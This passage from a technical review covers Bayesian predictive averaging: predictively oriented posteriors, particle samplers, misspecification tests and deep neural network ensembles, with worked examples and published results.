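Lai and colleagues also compared the method with ordinary variational inference on seven standard statistical models with real data. Training on a score usually improved that score on held-out data, often slightly and sometimes greatly, but ordinary variational inference had the better interval score on a model of household radon levels. The exact posterior, sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, did not predict much better than its variational approximation. On one of the models, 200,000 training steps took 2 minutes with the ELBO, 4 with log loss, 10 with the CRPS and 57 with the interval score.

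### Weights that depend on the input

In regression, a single Q has to serve all inputs, which limits what averaging can repair. An average of straight lines has a mean that is again a straight line. Its variance is

Var(slope) z² + 2 Cov(slope, intercept) z + Var(intercept) + noise variance

at input z. If the true relationship is curved, such an average can only treat the curve as extra noise.

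Kock and colleagues remove this limit by letting Q change with the input. Their Q is a mixture of K normal distributions over the coefficients, and the mixture weights depend on z. For a linear regression, the averaged prediction is then a mixture of K regressions whose weights vary with the input, which statisticians call a mixture of experts. The regulariser pulls the average of Q over the training inputs towards the Bayesian posterior.

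One test used 1,000 points spread evenly over a square. Points in the top-left quarter had label 0, points in the bottom-right quarter had label 1, and the rest had either label with equal probability. A logistic regression cannot represent this pattern. With the regulariser's strength at 0.01, the new method learned four components, one for each quarter, and closely matched the true probabilities. At a strength of 100, it reproduced the ordinary Bayesian prediction.

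The method also helped on a harder task, telling gamma rays apart from background particles in 19,020 simulated telescope records with ten features each. When Kock and colleagues allowed 1% of the background particles to be misclassified as gamma rays, Bayesian logistic regression detected 8% of the gamma rays and the new method detected 32%. At a 20% false alarm rate, the two methods detected 73% and 89%, respectively.

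These gains come from a richer set of predictions than any fixed Q allows. An analyst could fit the equivalent mixture of experts directly, but Kock and colleagues argue that keeping the original parameters helps people improve the model. Their base model for quarterly AIDS cases in the United Kingdom from 1983 to 1990 was a Poisson regression with a quadratic trend. The new predictions flattened around the start of 1988, which the base model could not represent. An earlier analysis had proposed a break in the trend around July 1987, after the introduction of antibody tests.

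### Overfitting, restricted families and biased gradients

Minimising the ensemble loss on the data without a penalty is nonparametric maximum likelihood, which tends to put spikes of weight near individual observations. Morningstar and colleagues acknowledge that this overfits badly when the model is flexible, and they rely on the prior penalty to prevent it. They say their bound lets one minimise the objective for any finite m without worrying about overfitting.

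The bound does not support so much confidence. Its unknown constant plays the role of ψ, and their own upper limit for it is

½ s²βm + (1 + 1/(βm)) log m

where s measures how much the members' log losses fluctuate. With s = 1, β = 1 and m = 10, this allows a slack of 7.5 nats per observation, and the figure does not fall as n grows. Morningstar and colleagues reply that large m is not the regime of interest and recommend choosing β by cross-validation, which is a sensible safeguard but a different one from the theorem.

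In a regression with only 10 observations, Lai and colleagues found that training purely on the averaged prediction did worse than ordinary variational inference. With more data, it did better when the model was misspecified. They recommend the mixed objective for small samples. A simple family for Q also limits overfitting, since a normal distribution over one parameter has only two numbers to adjust.

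But a simple family can also hide the benefit of averaging. Even with the right objective, no normal Q can reproduce the dip between two clusters of readings at −2 and 2, which tempering also missed. Families that treat parameters as independent remove the covariance from the variance formula for straight lines, so the added variance is always smallest at z = 0. Such a Q cannot match noise that rises steadily from negative inputs to positive ones. Normalizing flows and mixtures avoid both restrictions, but Lai and colleagues concede that learning a whole distribution is harder than learning a parameter and limits the method in models with very many parameters.

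Sampling also makes the optimisation harder, because lowering the ensemble loss requires the gradient of log p_Q(x), and the logarithm of an average over M sampled members is a biased estimate of log p_Q(x). With M = 1, the gradient is that of ordinary variational inference. The M-sample gradient is unbiased for the M-sample objective of Morningstar and colleagues. An algorithm that uses few samples therefore minimises that objective instead of the ensemble loss, and so undervalues disagreement between members.

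Lai and colleagues also derive a gradient for log loss that is unbiased for any number of samples. They draw members from Q and accept each with probability p_θ(x)/C, where C is an upper limit on the density. The accepted members follow a distribution proportional to q(θ)p_θ(x), and the gradient of log p_Q(x) is the average of the gradient of log q(θ) over that distribution. Surprising observations require more draws. For the instrument with Q = N(0, 3), a reading of 0 needs two draws on average before one is accepted, and a reading of 6 needs about 180. Lai and colleagues saw little benefit over the biased gradient in practice. Kock and colleagues mostly avoid sampling, because the prediction in their regressions depends on the coefficients only through one weighted sum, and they can average over that sum accurately with a few well-chosen points.

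## Predictively oriented posteriors

Variational methods search for Q within a family the analyst chooses in advance, and a poor choice can hide the benefit of averaging. McLatchie and colleagues remove this restriction. Their predictively oriented (PrO) posterior is the best Q among all distributions over the parameter, and it works with any proper scoring rule.

### Scoring the members or scoring their average

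Write S(P, x) for the score of a prediction P when the outcome is x, where lower is better. Log loss is the case S(P, x) = −log p(x). A Gibbs posterior is the Q that minimises

(λ/n) Σ_i E_Q[ S(P_θ, x_i) ] + KL(Q ‖ Π)

and the PrO posterior is the Q that minimises

(λ/n) Σ_i S(P_Q, x_i) + KL(Q ‖ Π)

The Gibbs and PrO objectives use the same scoring rule S, data, prior Π, penalty and total data weight λ, which equals wn in the notation for tempered posteriors. They differ only in when they average over Q. The Gibbs objective scores each member P_θ separately and then averages the scores over Q. The PrO objective first averages the members into P_Q and then scores P_Q. With log loss and λ = n, the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

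The two objectives differ by the Jensen gap for the chosen score. For the squared MMD and similar scores, the gap has a simple form:

S(P_Q, x) = E_Q[ S(P_θ, x) ] − ½ E[ MMD²(P_θ, P_θ′) ]

Here θ and θ′ are independent draws from Q. The gap depends on how much the members disagree, but not on the outcome. Suppose two weather models with equal weight give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. If the similarity function is 1 for identical outcomes and 0 otherwise, the gap is 0.08 whether or not it rains. Under log loss, the gap is 0.043 if it rains and 0.294 if it stays dry.

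With the squared MMD, the PrO objective is the one Shen and colleagues used for deterministic simulators. They did not analyse in depth how their Q behaves, but McLatchie and colleagues supplied a theory.

### What replaces Bayes' rule

A Gibbs posterior has an explicit density, whereas the density of a PrO posterior solves an equation in which it appears on both sides. For log loss the equation is

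q(θ) ∝ π(θ) × exp( (λ/n) Σ_i p_θ(x_i) / p_Q(x_i) )

The Bayesian posterior has Σ_i log p_θ(x_i) in the exponent instead. Log densities have no lower limit, so a single observation can eliminate a member that gives it almost no density. Density ratios are never negative, so a member gains weight from the observations it predicts better than the current average and loses little on the others. If P_Q equals P0, the ratio averages 1 over the data for every θ, so nothing makes the posterior concentrate on a single member.

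The equation also shows why PrO posteriors lack the coherence of Bayes' rule. A Bayesian can discard old data, keep the current posterior and multiply it by the density of each new observation. In the PrO equation, a new observation changes p_Q, and therefore the terms for all earlier observations, so the analyst has to keep the data and solve the problem again.

A flat prior worked for the instrument's Bayesian posterior, but it doesn't work here. The exponent is never negative, so q would stay above a positive constant along the whole line and could not integrate to 1. A proper prior avoids this problem. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proves that a unique PrO posterior exists under log loss if the prior has a positive density and the members' densities are positive, bounded and continuous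 in θ.

### The main theorem

Write D_S(P, P0) for the expected score of P minus that of P0, which for log loss is the KL divergence. McLatchie and colleagues first bound the performance of the PrO posterior Q_n learned from n observations:

expected D_S(P_Qn, P0) ≤ min_Q { D_S(P_Q, P0) + KL(Q ‖ Π)/λ } + ν_n

The term ν_n covers sampling error. It is of order log(n)/√n for bounded scores and can be larger for others. The learning rate λ grows like √n, up to logarithmic factors. Because the minimum runs over every Q, one can insert a convenient Q for each case:

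| Case | Gibbs posterior | PrO posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Well specified | converges to the truth | is worse than Gibbs by at most order ν_n |
| Trivial misspecification | converges to the best single member | does too, with an excess of at most order ν_n |
| Non-trivial misspecification | converges to the best single member | beats Gibbs once n is large enough, and comes within order ν_n of the best average |
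| Convex recovery | converges to the best single member | comes within order ν_n of P0 itself |

In the last two cases, the advantage of the PrO posterior approaches the difference between the best single member and the best average. For the instrument under log loss, this difference is 0.807 nats.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The observations are independent.
- The score is convex in the prediction, as all common ones are.
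- The average score on the data is close to the expected score for every Q at once.
- The prior puts enough mass near the best member.
- For the misspecified cases, some best average exists, and either its Q has a finite KL divergence from the prior or it consists of finitely many members with enough prior mass around each.

The third assumption is the hardest to meet under log loss. For the instrument, the loss of the member centred at M differs from its expected value by about M times the sample mean. The difference grows without bound as M grows, so the assumption fails unless the analyst restricts the centres to a bounded interval.

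McLatchie and colleagues stress that the PrO posterior's advantage holds in finite samples, but the required sample size depends on unknown constants. Their proof needs KL(Q* ‖ Π)/λ + ν_n to be less than a quarter of the advantage, where Q* is the distribution that gives the best average. If we set the constants and the KL divergence to 1, the condition is met at about 8,000 readings for an advantage of 0.807 nats and about 6 million for an advantage of 0.05 nats. In experiments, the advantage appears with much less data. The guarantee covers only the exact minimiser, not variational approximations to it.

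### The price when the model is right

For a well-specified model, the theorem allows the PrO posterior to do worse than the Gibbs posterior by an amount of order log(n)/√n, which is 0.092 at n = 10,000 if the constant is 1. McLatchie and colleagues conclude that this gap is little to worry about, but the Bayesian predictive distribution approaches the true distribution much faster, at a rate of 1/n. For the instrument, its average KL divergence is about 1/(2n), or 0.00005 after 10,000 readings.

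Suppose the instrument's readings really come from N(0, 1) and Q is normal with a small variance v. If the sample variance is exactly 1, spreading Q raises the ensemble loss by only about v²/4 per reading. The prior penalty contains the term −½ log v, which falls as v grows. Minimising λv²/4 − ½ log v gives v = 1/√λ. The table uses a wide prior and 10,000 readings.

| Posterior | Standard deviation of Q | Average KL divergence from the truth |
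|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| PrO with λ = n | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| PrO with λ = √n | 0.33 | 0.003 |

If the data have the same weight as under Bayes' rule, the PrO posterior's excess loss still shrinks at the 1/n rate, but is about twice that of the Bayesian posterior. With λ = √n, which McLatchie and colleagues use in most of their experiments, the excess loss is of order 1/√n, and the slow rate in the theorem actually occurs.

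They also argue that Q concentrates around the true parameter at a rate of n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for Bayes, and attribute the slowdown to the learning rate rather than the PrO objective. This does not hold for the instrument, where Q narrows like n^(−1/4) even with λ = n, and only like n^(−1/8) with λ = √n. Their argument treats the squared distance between predictions as proportional to the variance of Q, but for the instrument it is proportional to the square of that variance, because a small spread barely changes the averaged density.

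With a small learning rate, the posterior also needs more data to overcome a bad prior. The theorem's λ = √n/log(n) is about 11 at n = 10,000, so the data carry only as much weight against the prior as 11 observations would under Bayes' rule. If the instrument's true variance is 4 and the prior is N(0, 100), the best normal Q then predicts a variance of about 4.5. The resulting loss is only 0.004 nats here, but it would be larger if the prior were centred in the wrong place.

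### Coverage of prediction intervals

Under convex recovery, and for most common scores, the probability that the PrO predictive distribution gives to any fixed range of outcomes converges to the true probability. McLatchie and colleagues prove a stronger result under log loss, for ranges the analyst picks after seeing the data. If the PrO predictive distribution gives such a range a probability of 95%, the share of new observations that fall in it, averaged over training sets, tends to 95%.

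The proof uses the fact that the probabilities two distributions assign to any range differ by at most their total variation distance, which is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats therefore limits the coverage error to ten percentage points. For the instrument, the Bayesian 95% prediction interval contains only about 67% of new readings however large the sample, whereas the coverage of the PrO interval approaches 95% as the sample grows. If no average reproduces P0, some coverage error can remain.

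### Four data sets

McLatchie and colleagues tested a synthetic pattern that Kock and colleagues also used, and of their experiments this one fits the theory best. The pattern is a square with label 0 in the top-left quarter, label 1 in the bottom-right quarter and random labels elsewhere. The best single logistic regression has an expected log loss of about 0.47, compared with 0.35 for the true label probabilities. An average of two logistic regressions can come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities if one switches steeply from 0 to 1 at the vertical midline and the other does so at the horizontal midline. Their predictions agree in the two quarters with fixed labels and average to 1/2 in the other two. The Bayesian posterior settled on one diagonal boundary and was overconfident in the quarters with random labels, while the PrO posterior's predictions were close to the truth.

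The golf data give the distance and outcome of 5,988 putts by professionals. The model is a logistic regression with an intercept and a slope for distance. The Bayesian posterior concentrated around one curve, as did a martingale posterior, which here amounts to refitting the model to randomly reweighted versions of the data. The PrO posterior had two peaks for the slope and gave widely varying success probabilities for long putts. Its distribution for the effect of one more foot of distance had two peaks at middle distances and one at very short and very long distances.

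In a model of house prices in 506 Boston districts, each district's median price is θ times the average price in neighbouring districts, plus normal noise. The Gibbs posterior for θ had one peak, while the PrO posterior had a large peak between 0.8 and 1.0 and a small one between 1.2 and 1.4. The PrO posterior also predicted left-out districts better. Squared MMD and log loss gave similar results.

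The largest data set contains about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. A regression with 21 parameters and a fixed noise variance predicts each object's redshift, the stretching of its light by the expansion of the universe, from its brightness in several colour bands. Most redshifts are low, but there is a long tail of high ones. The Bayesian prediction intervals were too narrow above the 90% level. The PrO intervals had much better coverage, and the PrO posterior had a lower log loss in tenfold cross-validation. The experiment does not separate the benefit of averaging from the harm done by a rigid noise model, which an analyst could also have addressed by fitting a regression with heavy-tailed noise.

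### Two kinds of golfer?

McLatchie and colleagues suggest that the two peaks in the golf posterior may reflect two groups of professionals whose skills differ more as putts get longer. They treat the multiple peaks at middle distances as further support for this explanation.

We can't test this explanation with these data, because they don't record who hit each putt. A putt either goes in or misses, so the log loss of an averaged prediction depends on Q only through the average success probability at each distance. Two groups of golfers with different logistic curves would therefore produce data that look the same as if all golfers shared the groups' average curve. That shared curve would not be logistic, and the PrO posterior would have to imitate it by mixing logistic curves. Golfers whose form changes from day to day could also produce the same data. The bag of coins has the same problem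 when each coin is flipped only once.

A single non-logistic curve is quite plausible. Gelman and Nolan, who published the putting data in 2002, modelled success through the golfer's error in the angle of the shot, which gives a non-logistic curve. If a single curve like this is correct, neither peak in the distribution of the slope describes any golfer.

Repeated putts by the same people would help. Suppose that, at some distance, half the golfers sink 60% of their putts and the other half 20%. A randomly chosen golfer would then sink two in a row 20% of the time, compared with 16% if every golfer sank 40%.

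The prior also shapes the peaks, because among all the distributions Q with the same average curve, the KL penalty selects the one closest to the prior. Predictions can converge while the distributions over θ do not, as in the example with an unattainable optimum.

The Boston posterior needs similar care. Its smaller peak comes from expensive districts with cheaper neighbours. But the survey recorded every median price above $50,000 as $50,000, which created the second cluster of prices in the data, so part of the pattern is an artefact of the recording. The peaks are useful for showing where the model fails, but we need other evidence to explain why.

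### Computing the posterior with interacting particles

Standard samplers need a density that they can evaluate at any θ, up to a constant, and the PrO posterior does not provide one. McLatchie and colleagues generalise an algorithm that Shen and colleagues used, in which a set of parameter values, called particles, stands in for Q. For log loss it works as follows:

1. Draw the particles from the prior.
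2. For each particle θ_j and observation x_i, compute the ratio r_ij between p_θj(x_i) and the average density that the particles give to x_i.
3. Move each particle a small step in the direction (λ/n) Σ_i r_ij ∇log p_θj(x_i) + ∇log π(θ_j), where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameter.
4. Add a small random movement, which keeps the particles spread out as the KL penalty requires.
5. Repeat many times, discard the early steps and pool the rest.

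If every r_ij equals 1, this is an ordinary sampler for the Gibbs posterior and the particles do not interact. Unequal ratios make the particles specialise in different readings. Suppose the instrument has two particles, at 0 and 3, and a reading of 4 arrives. The particle at 3 has a ratio of 2.0 and moves towards the reading. The particle at 0 has a ratio of 0.001 and barely moves, whereas under Bayes' rule the reading would pull it at full strength.

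The method requires choosing the number of particles and the step size, and a finite step size biases the result. McLatchie and colleagues concede that simple versions are computationally demanding in general and infeasible for high-dimensional problems.

### A density for all the particles together

A 2026 paper by McLatchie and colleagues makes the problem accessible to standard samplers. For a fixed number m of particles, the algorithm above, run with tiny steps, settles into a distribution over all m particles jointly. This distribution has an explicit density. For log loss it is proportional to

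π(θ_1) × … × π(θ_m) × Π_i [ (1/m) Σ_j p_θj(x_i) ]^(mλ/n)

With m = 1, this is the tempered Bayesian posterior. For larger m, it is the posterior for an equally weighted mixture of m members, with each observation counted mλ/n times. The factor of m balances the m copies of the prior.

With m particles, the distribution of a single particle approximates the PrO posterior to within a KL divergence of at most order λ/m. For 10,000 observations and λ = √n/log(n), λ/m is 0.04 with 256 particles. In the redshift experiment, λ was about as large as the number of observations, and 256 particles give a λ/m of about 300, so the bound is uninformative. The approximation affects predictions less, because it adds only a term of order 1/m to their error.

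With the density, analysts can use any sampler, including ones that remove the step-size bias or need no derivatives. McLatchie and colleagues used a derivative-free sampler for a non-differentiable model of neutrons scattering off calcium nuclei. The Bayesian 68% prediction band contained only half the measurements, and the PrO band represented the uncertainty much better.

For log loss they also derive a faster sampler, which applies when mλ/n is a whole number. It makes that many copies of each observation and alternates between two steps:

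1. Assign each copy to a particle at random, with probability proportional to the density that the particle gives to the observation.
2. Update each particle by Bayes' rule, using only the copies assigned to it.

The second step can run in parallel for all particles. On crime counts for 85 regions of France in the 1830s, the new sampler took about two minutes to produce 4,000 draws with 256 particles, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took about four hours. With 16 particles, the sampler took about as long as ordinary Bayesian inference, and the PrO posterior already predicted left-out regions better than the Bayesian one.

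### One number per observation

Javeed and colleagues avoid particles by solving a different but equivalent problem, known in optimisation as the dual. The original problem searches over all distributions Q. The dual for log loss has n + 1 variables, one number α_i for each observation and one that makes Q integrate to 1. With a KL penalty, a formula gives the last variable, and the analyst maximises

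(1/n) Σ_i (1 + log α_i) − (1/λ) log Z(α)

where Z(α) is the prior average of exp((λ/n) Σ_i α_i p_θ(x_i)). The solution has α_i = 1/p_Q(x_i), which turns the exponent into the one in the PrO equation. So n numbers determine the whole posterior, however complicated its shape. For the instrument with P_Q = N(0, 4), a reading of 0 has α of about 5 and a reading of 4 has about 37.

To check a numerical solution with the dual, one computes Q from the α_i, then p_Q(x_i) from Q, and compares p_Q(x_i) with 1/α_i. The main difficulty is computing Z(α), an integral over all parameters. A grid works for one or two parameters, but not for many.

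Javeed and colleagues also bound the excess log loss of an approximate solution by a sum of terms for sampling error, the distance between Q and the prior, and numerical error. The bound holds even if no Q attains the best average.

### PrO posteriors over functions

In a Gaussian process, the parameter is a function, so Q must be a distribution over functions. Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock (2026), in *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors*, prove that finding Q reduces to a finite-dimensional problem. Because the loss depends only on the function's values at the n inputs, it is enough to find the best distribution over those values and use the prior, conditioned on them, for the rest of the function. For large data sets, they use a smaller set of inducing points.

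Jankowiak and colleagues restricted this distribution to be normal. Lau and colleagues allow any shape, so the prediction at one input can have several peaks. They sample from the distribution by assigning copies of observations to particles, as above. They choose the noise variance on held-out data, because fitting it on the same data would drive it to zero as Q placed functions exactly through the training points.

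The table gives log loss per test observation for some of their data sets. In the last two regression rows, both methods use inducing points.

| Data | Training sensors or total observations | Ordinary Gaussian process | PrO version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic on San Jose freeways | 200 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Traffic on San Jose freeways | 275 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| Computer hardware ("machine") | 209 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
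| Stock returns | 536 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Skill in a video game | 3,338 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 1.06 | 0.64 |

On the traffic data, the gain grows with the number of sensors, as expected if the ordinary posterior has concentrated on one function while the PrO posterior still improves. Lau and colleagues found the ordinary model reasonably well specified on the two data sets with no gain. These comparisons used the same prior over functions for both versions, which isolates the effect of the PrO objective. The prior's settings still matter, since on the video game data a PrO version with settings from Jankowiak and colleagues' method had a loss of 1.01, worse than the ordinary Gaussian process.

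### Testing whether the model is wrong

Bayesian and PrO predictions should agree in large samples if the model is right, and differ if some average of members does better. Liu and colleagues turn this into a test:

1. Compute both posteriors from the data, with λ = n.
2. At each input, measure the squared MMD between the two predictive distributions, and average over the inputs.
3. Simulate many datasets from the model, with its parameters at the Bayesian posterior mean, and repeat the first two steps on each.
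4. Reject the model if the value from the real data is larger than, say, 95% of the simulated values.

They compute both posteriors by moving particles along deterministic paths. Their method differs from a standard algorithm for the Bayesian posterior by one line of code, which adds the ratios r_ij. In simulated regressions, the test statistic was far out in the tail of the simulated values when the model was wrong. The test's power increased with more data and decreased with more parameters. Changing the weight of the prior tenfold hardly changed the results.

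The test should reject a correct model only 5% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove this for large samples if the model is linear in its parameters, the log prior density has a bounded slope (which excludes normal priors), and the difference between the two predictions shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. They leave open whether the last condition holds. It narrowly fails for the instrument, where the predictive variances differ by about 1/√n. The test would probably still work there, because with a wide prior a shift in all the readings shifts both predictions equally.

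The test detects only errors that averaging can reduce, so it misses trivial misspecification. If the instrument's true variance is 1/4, both posteriors concentrate on a single member of the model, and their predictions agree even more closely than they would for data from the model. The test therefore accepts the model even though it is badly wrong.

The many simulations also require a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues therefore only compared the two posteriors by eye in a seismology problem, where the task is to reconstruct underground wave speeds from travel times between 16 sensors. The model had 441 unknown speeds and 256 simulated measurements. The posteriors looked almost identical when the model used the right sensor positions and clearly different when it used wrong ones. Computing both took about twice as long as computing the Bayesian posterior alone.

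### Dependence on the score and on independent data

If some average reproduces P0, every proper score leads to the same predictions in large samples. Otherwise, the best average depends on the score. The score also determines how much outliers affect the predictions. Suppose one of the instrument's 25 readings is a mistyped 40. Under log loss with an N(0, 100) prior, the PrO posterior puts about 3% of its weight near 40, so it predicts more readings near 40 instead of ignoring this one. Bayes' rule does more damage because it shifts the centre of all predictions. A bounded score such as the squared MMD gives the outlier less influence.

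The main theorem assumes independent observations, but the Boston prices, the French crime counts and the epidemic curves that McLatchie and colleagues simulated are not independent. In one simulation, the infection rate dropped from 0.25 to 0.20 partway through, as it might after a lockdown, but the model assumed a constant rate. The PrO prediction was wider and less wrong than the Bayesian and Gibbs predictions, which were narrow and wrong.

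With data like these, an analyst must also decide what counts as one observation. The PrO objective scores the prediction for each day separately, so Q can be right about every day and still be wrong about how the days are correlated. A hospital planning its beds for a month needs to know whether a bad first week makes a bad second week more likely. To learn this, the analyst would have to score whole curves, as with pairs of coin flips, which requires data from many epidemics instead of one.

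## Ensembles of neural networks

Deep learning practitioners mostly average networks without optimising a mixing distribution. To build a deep ensemble, they train the same network several times independently on the same data, from different random starting weights and with the data in a different random order. They then average the predicted class probabilities. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed this in 2017 as a simple alternative to Bayesian neural networks. With M networks, the mixing distribution Q puts weight 1/M on each network's trained parameters.

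Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) reproduced this gain in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, using image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A single network classified 94.1% of the test images correctly, with a log loss of 0.237, while a deep ensemble classified 95.2% correctly, with a log loss of 0.152.

Most of the gain comes from the first few networks. This follows from a property of the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. The ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average by exactly the variance of their predicted probabilities, summed over the classes. If V is this variance over all possible training runs, the expected score of M networks exceeds that of an unlimited ensemble by V/M. Ten networks therefore capture 90% of the possible gain over a single network. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*,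 McAfee and Barnes (2025) trained 100 networks on simulated climate data to forecast the El Niño cycle up to 24 months ahead. Accuracy and probabilistic scores levelled off at about 10 to 20 networks.

### Three explanations

Researchers disagree about where the gain comes from. In 2020, Wilson and Izmailov explained it as approximate Bayesian averaging. A neural network's posterior has many separate peaks, or modes. With the usual priors, most of its mass lies near weight settings that fit the training data well, so separately trained networks can approximate posterior samples from different modes. A Gaussian variational approximation covers only one mode. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) also sets out assumptions under which an ensemble is an approximate Bayesian method.

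Masegosa explains the benefit of ensembles by misspecification. The average of several networks can lie outside the model class and closer to the truth, so the variance term favors networks that disagree. A third explanation does not depend on Bayesian inference or misspecification. Training is random, so each run makes its own errors, and averaging cancels some of them.

The explanations make different predictions:

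| Explanation | Ensemble against one larger network | Making the members disagree more |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging over modes | the ensemble has better uncertainty estimates, especially on unfamiliar inputs | helps only if Q moves closer to the posterior |
| Richer set of predictions | the larger network catches up once it can represent the average itself | helps |
| Averaging out training randomness | the larger network catches up if its results vary less between runs | does not help, and does harm if it makes the members worse |

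### Is an ensemble an approximate posterior?

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* that if the training loss has separate local minima, each network converges to the minimum whose valley contains its starting point. The weight of a minimum in Q is therefore the probability of starting in its valley, regardless of the valley's depth.

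For example, suppose a single weight starts from N(0, 1) and a ridge in the loss at 1 separates two valleys. About 84% of networks end in the left valley. The posterior instead depends on how well each valley fits the data. If the loss in one valley is lower by 0.01 nats per observation, 1,000 observations multiply its posterior odds by about 22,000. Wild and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles are not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense. Their theorem assumes countably many minima, whereas the minima of real networks form continuous regions, but the dependence on the starting distribution remains.

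Wild and colleagues also built two ensembles with better guarantees. One adds random noise and a pull towards the prior during training, so that each network's distribution converges to the posterior. The other also makes the networks repel each other. Across eight regression data sets, the plain and noisy ensembles each had the lowest log loss on three, and the repulsive one on two. They attribute these mixed results to the huge number of minima. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima and 20 networks, 16 of the networks were each alone in a minimum under every method, and none escaped. The experiment therefore does not show how an ensemble would compare with the exact posterior.

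Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, defend the Bayesian reading of ensembles by learning the prior from the data. They maximise the ELBO over both Q and the prior Π. For any Q, the best prior is Q itself, which makes the KL penalty zero. The ELBO then equals the average log-likelihood under Q, which is highest when Q puts all its weight on the parameter settings that fit the data best. An ensemble of such settings is therefore both the prior and the exact posterior, because Bayes' rule leaves the weights unchanged when all members fit the data equally well.

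The proof is correct but explains little about the gain. A single best-fitting network satisfies the same conditions, so the proof justifies using one network as much as using ten. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not determine which optimal prior gives the best uncertainty estimates, but they suggest that a more diverse one might.

### More exact averaging, and inputs from elsewhere

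If ensembles work because they approximate the posterior, a better approximation should work better. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues tested this with the compute-intensive sampler they had used to study cold posteriors. The sampled posterior beat deep ensembles on test data like the training data but did badly on corrupted images. They reported in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) that it could do worse on such images than a single ordinary network.

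Their explanation involves inputs that never vary in training, such as the corner pixels of handwritten digits, which are always black. The weights attached to these pixels do not affect the training predictions, so their posterior equals their prior. When test images have noise in the corners, every sampled network multiplies that noise by random weights. Ordinary training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This shrinks the unused weights towards zero, so the noise has little effect on the network's predictions.

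Suppose a linear regression has outcome noise with variance 1 and 100 inputs that are always zero in training, whose coefficients have N(0, 1) priors. If these inputs have standard deviation 0.5 at test time but do not affect the outcome, the Bayesian average adds 100 × 0.25 = 25 to the predicted variance. Its expected log loss is then 2.57 nats, compared with 1.42 for a regression that sets the coefficients to zero. More training data in which these inputs are zero would not help. So deep ensembles trained with weight decay do well on such inputs because they differ from the posterior.

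The case for sampling on familiar inputs has become stronger. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that sampling now takes about as much computation as training. They favour training several networks and then sampling around each one. They cite results for a network with 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10, where sampling had a log loss of 0.26 and a deep ensemble 0.30. For a 22-million-parameter network on another image task, the losses were 0.77 and 0.99, and both methods had 77% accuracy. Sampling around each solution can therefore improve on a deep ensemble, which uses only one point per solution.

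### One larger network

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and shifted versions of both. A single larger network that matched an ensemble's accuracy also matched its uncertainty estimates, even on the shifted data. Disagreement among an ensemble's members about an input also correlated strongly with how much a larger single network improved on that input. These results contradict the prediction that averaging over modes gives ensembles a special advantage on unfamiliar inputs.

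McAfee and Barnes found that ensembling helped more as simulated climate change moved the inputs away from the training period. The two findings are compatible, because McAfee and Barnes compared the ensemble with its own average member. The gap between the two widens on unfamiliar inputs, where the members disagree more, but a larger network may also close it.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss proved a version of this equivalence in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024). They studied regression on random features, which is like training only the last layer of a network and leaving the earlier layers at their random starting values. When each member has more features than observations, and so can fit the data exactly, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model.

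The reason is simplest for normally distributed features. A feature's value at a new input is a fixed combination of its values at the training inputs, plus an independent residual. Since every member reproduces the training outcomes exactly, the fixed combination leads every member to the same prediction, which is also that of the infinitely wide model. The residuals add an error with mean zero, and averaging cancels it. With D features and n observations, the variance of this error is proportional to 1/(D − n − 1). It is therefore proportional to

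- 1/(M(D − n − 1)) for an ensemble of M members, and
- 1/(MD − n − 1) for one model with all MD features.

The single model always has the smaller error. With 100 observations and ten members of 1,000 features each, the ensemble's error variance is 10% larger than the single model's, and with 200 features each it is 92% larger. So for these models, the disagreement between members measures how much adding features would reduce the error. Networks that also learn their features may not follow this theory exactly, but the theory agrees with the comparisons by Abe and colleagues.

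### Making the members disagree

If the gain came from a richer set of predictions, training the members to complement each other should increase it. Abe and colleagues tested this on nearly 600 classification ensembles in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2024). Sacrificing members' individual performance for more disagreement helped ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Discouraging disagreement often did not harm ensembles of large networks. In a wider comparison of more than 1,000 ensembles, mixing architectures and training methods helped much less than using larger networks, even though larger networks disagree less with each other.

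Jeffares and colleagues examined the most direct method, training all the networks together to minimise the ensemble loss, in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023). The networks learned to disagree in ways that looked useful on the training data but did not generalise. For example, suppose two networks make the same predictions and are trained with squared error. If one adds c to every prediction and the other subtracts c, their average stays the same. The average member loss and the measured diversity both rise by c², so the extra diversity does not improve the ensemble.

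A further obstacle with large classifiers is that averaging barely reduces their loss on the training data. A classifier's log loss cannot be negative, so the Jensen gap is at most the average member loss. If the networks have learned their training images almost perfectly, with an average loss of 0.001 per image, the gap on those images is at most 0.001. On Zamyatin and colleagues' test images, averaging reduced the loss by 0.085. The ensemble loss on the training data is therefore a poor guide to which members to combine, even though the ensemble loss on new data is the right quantity to minimise.

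### Tuning the ensemble as a whole

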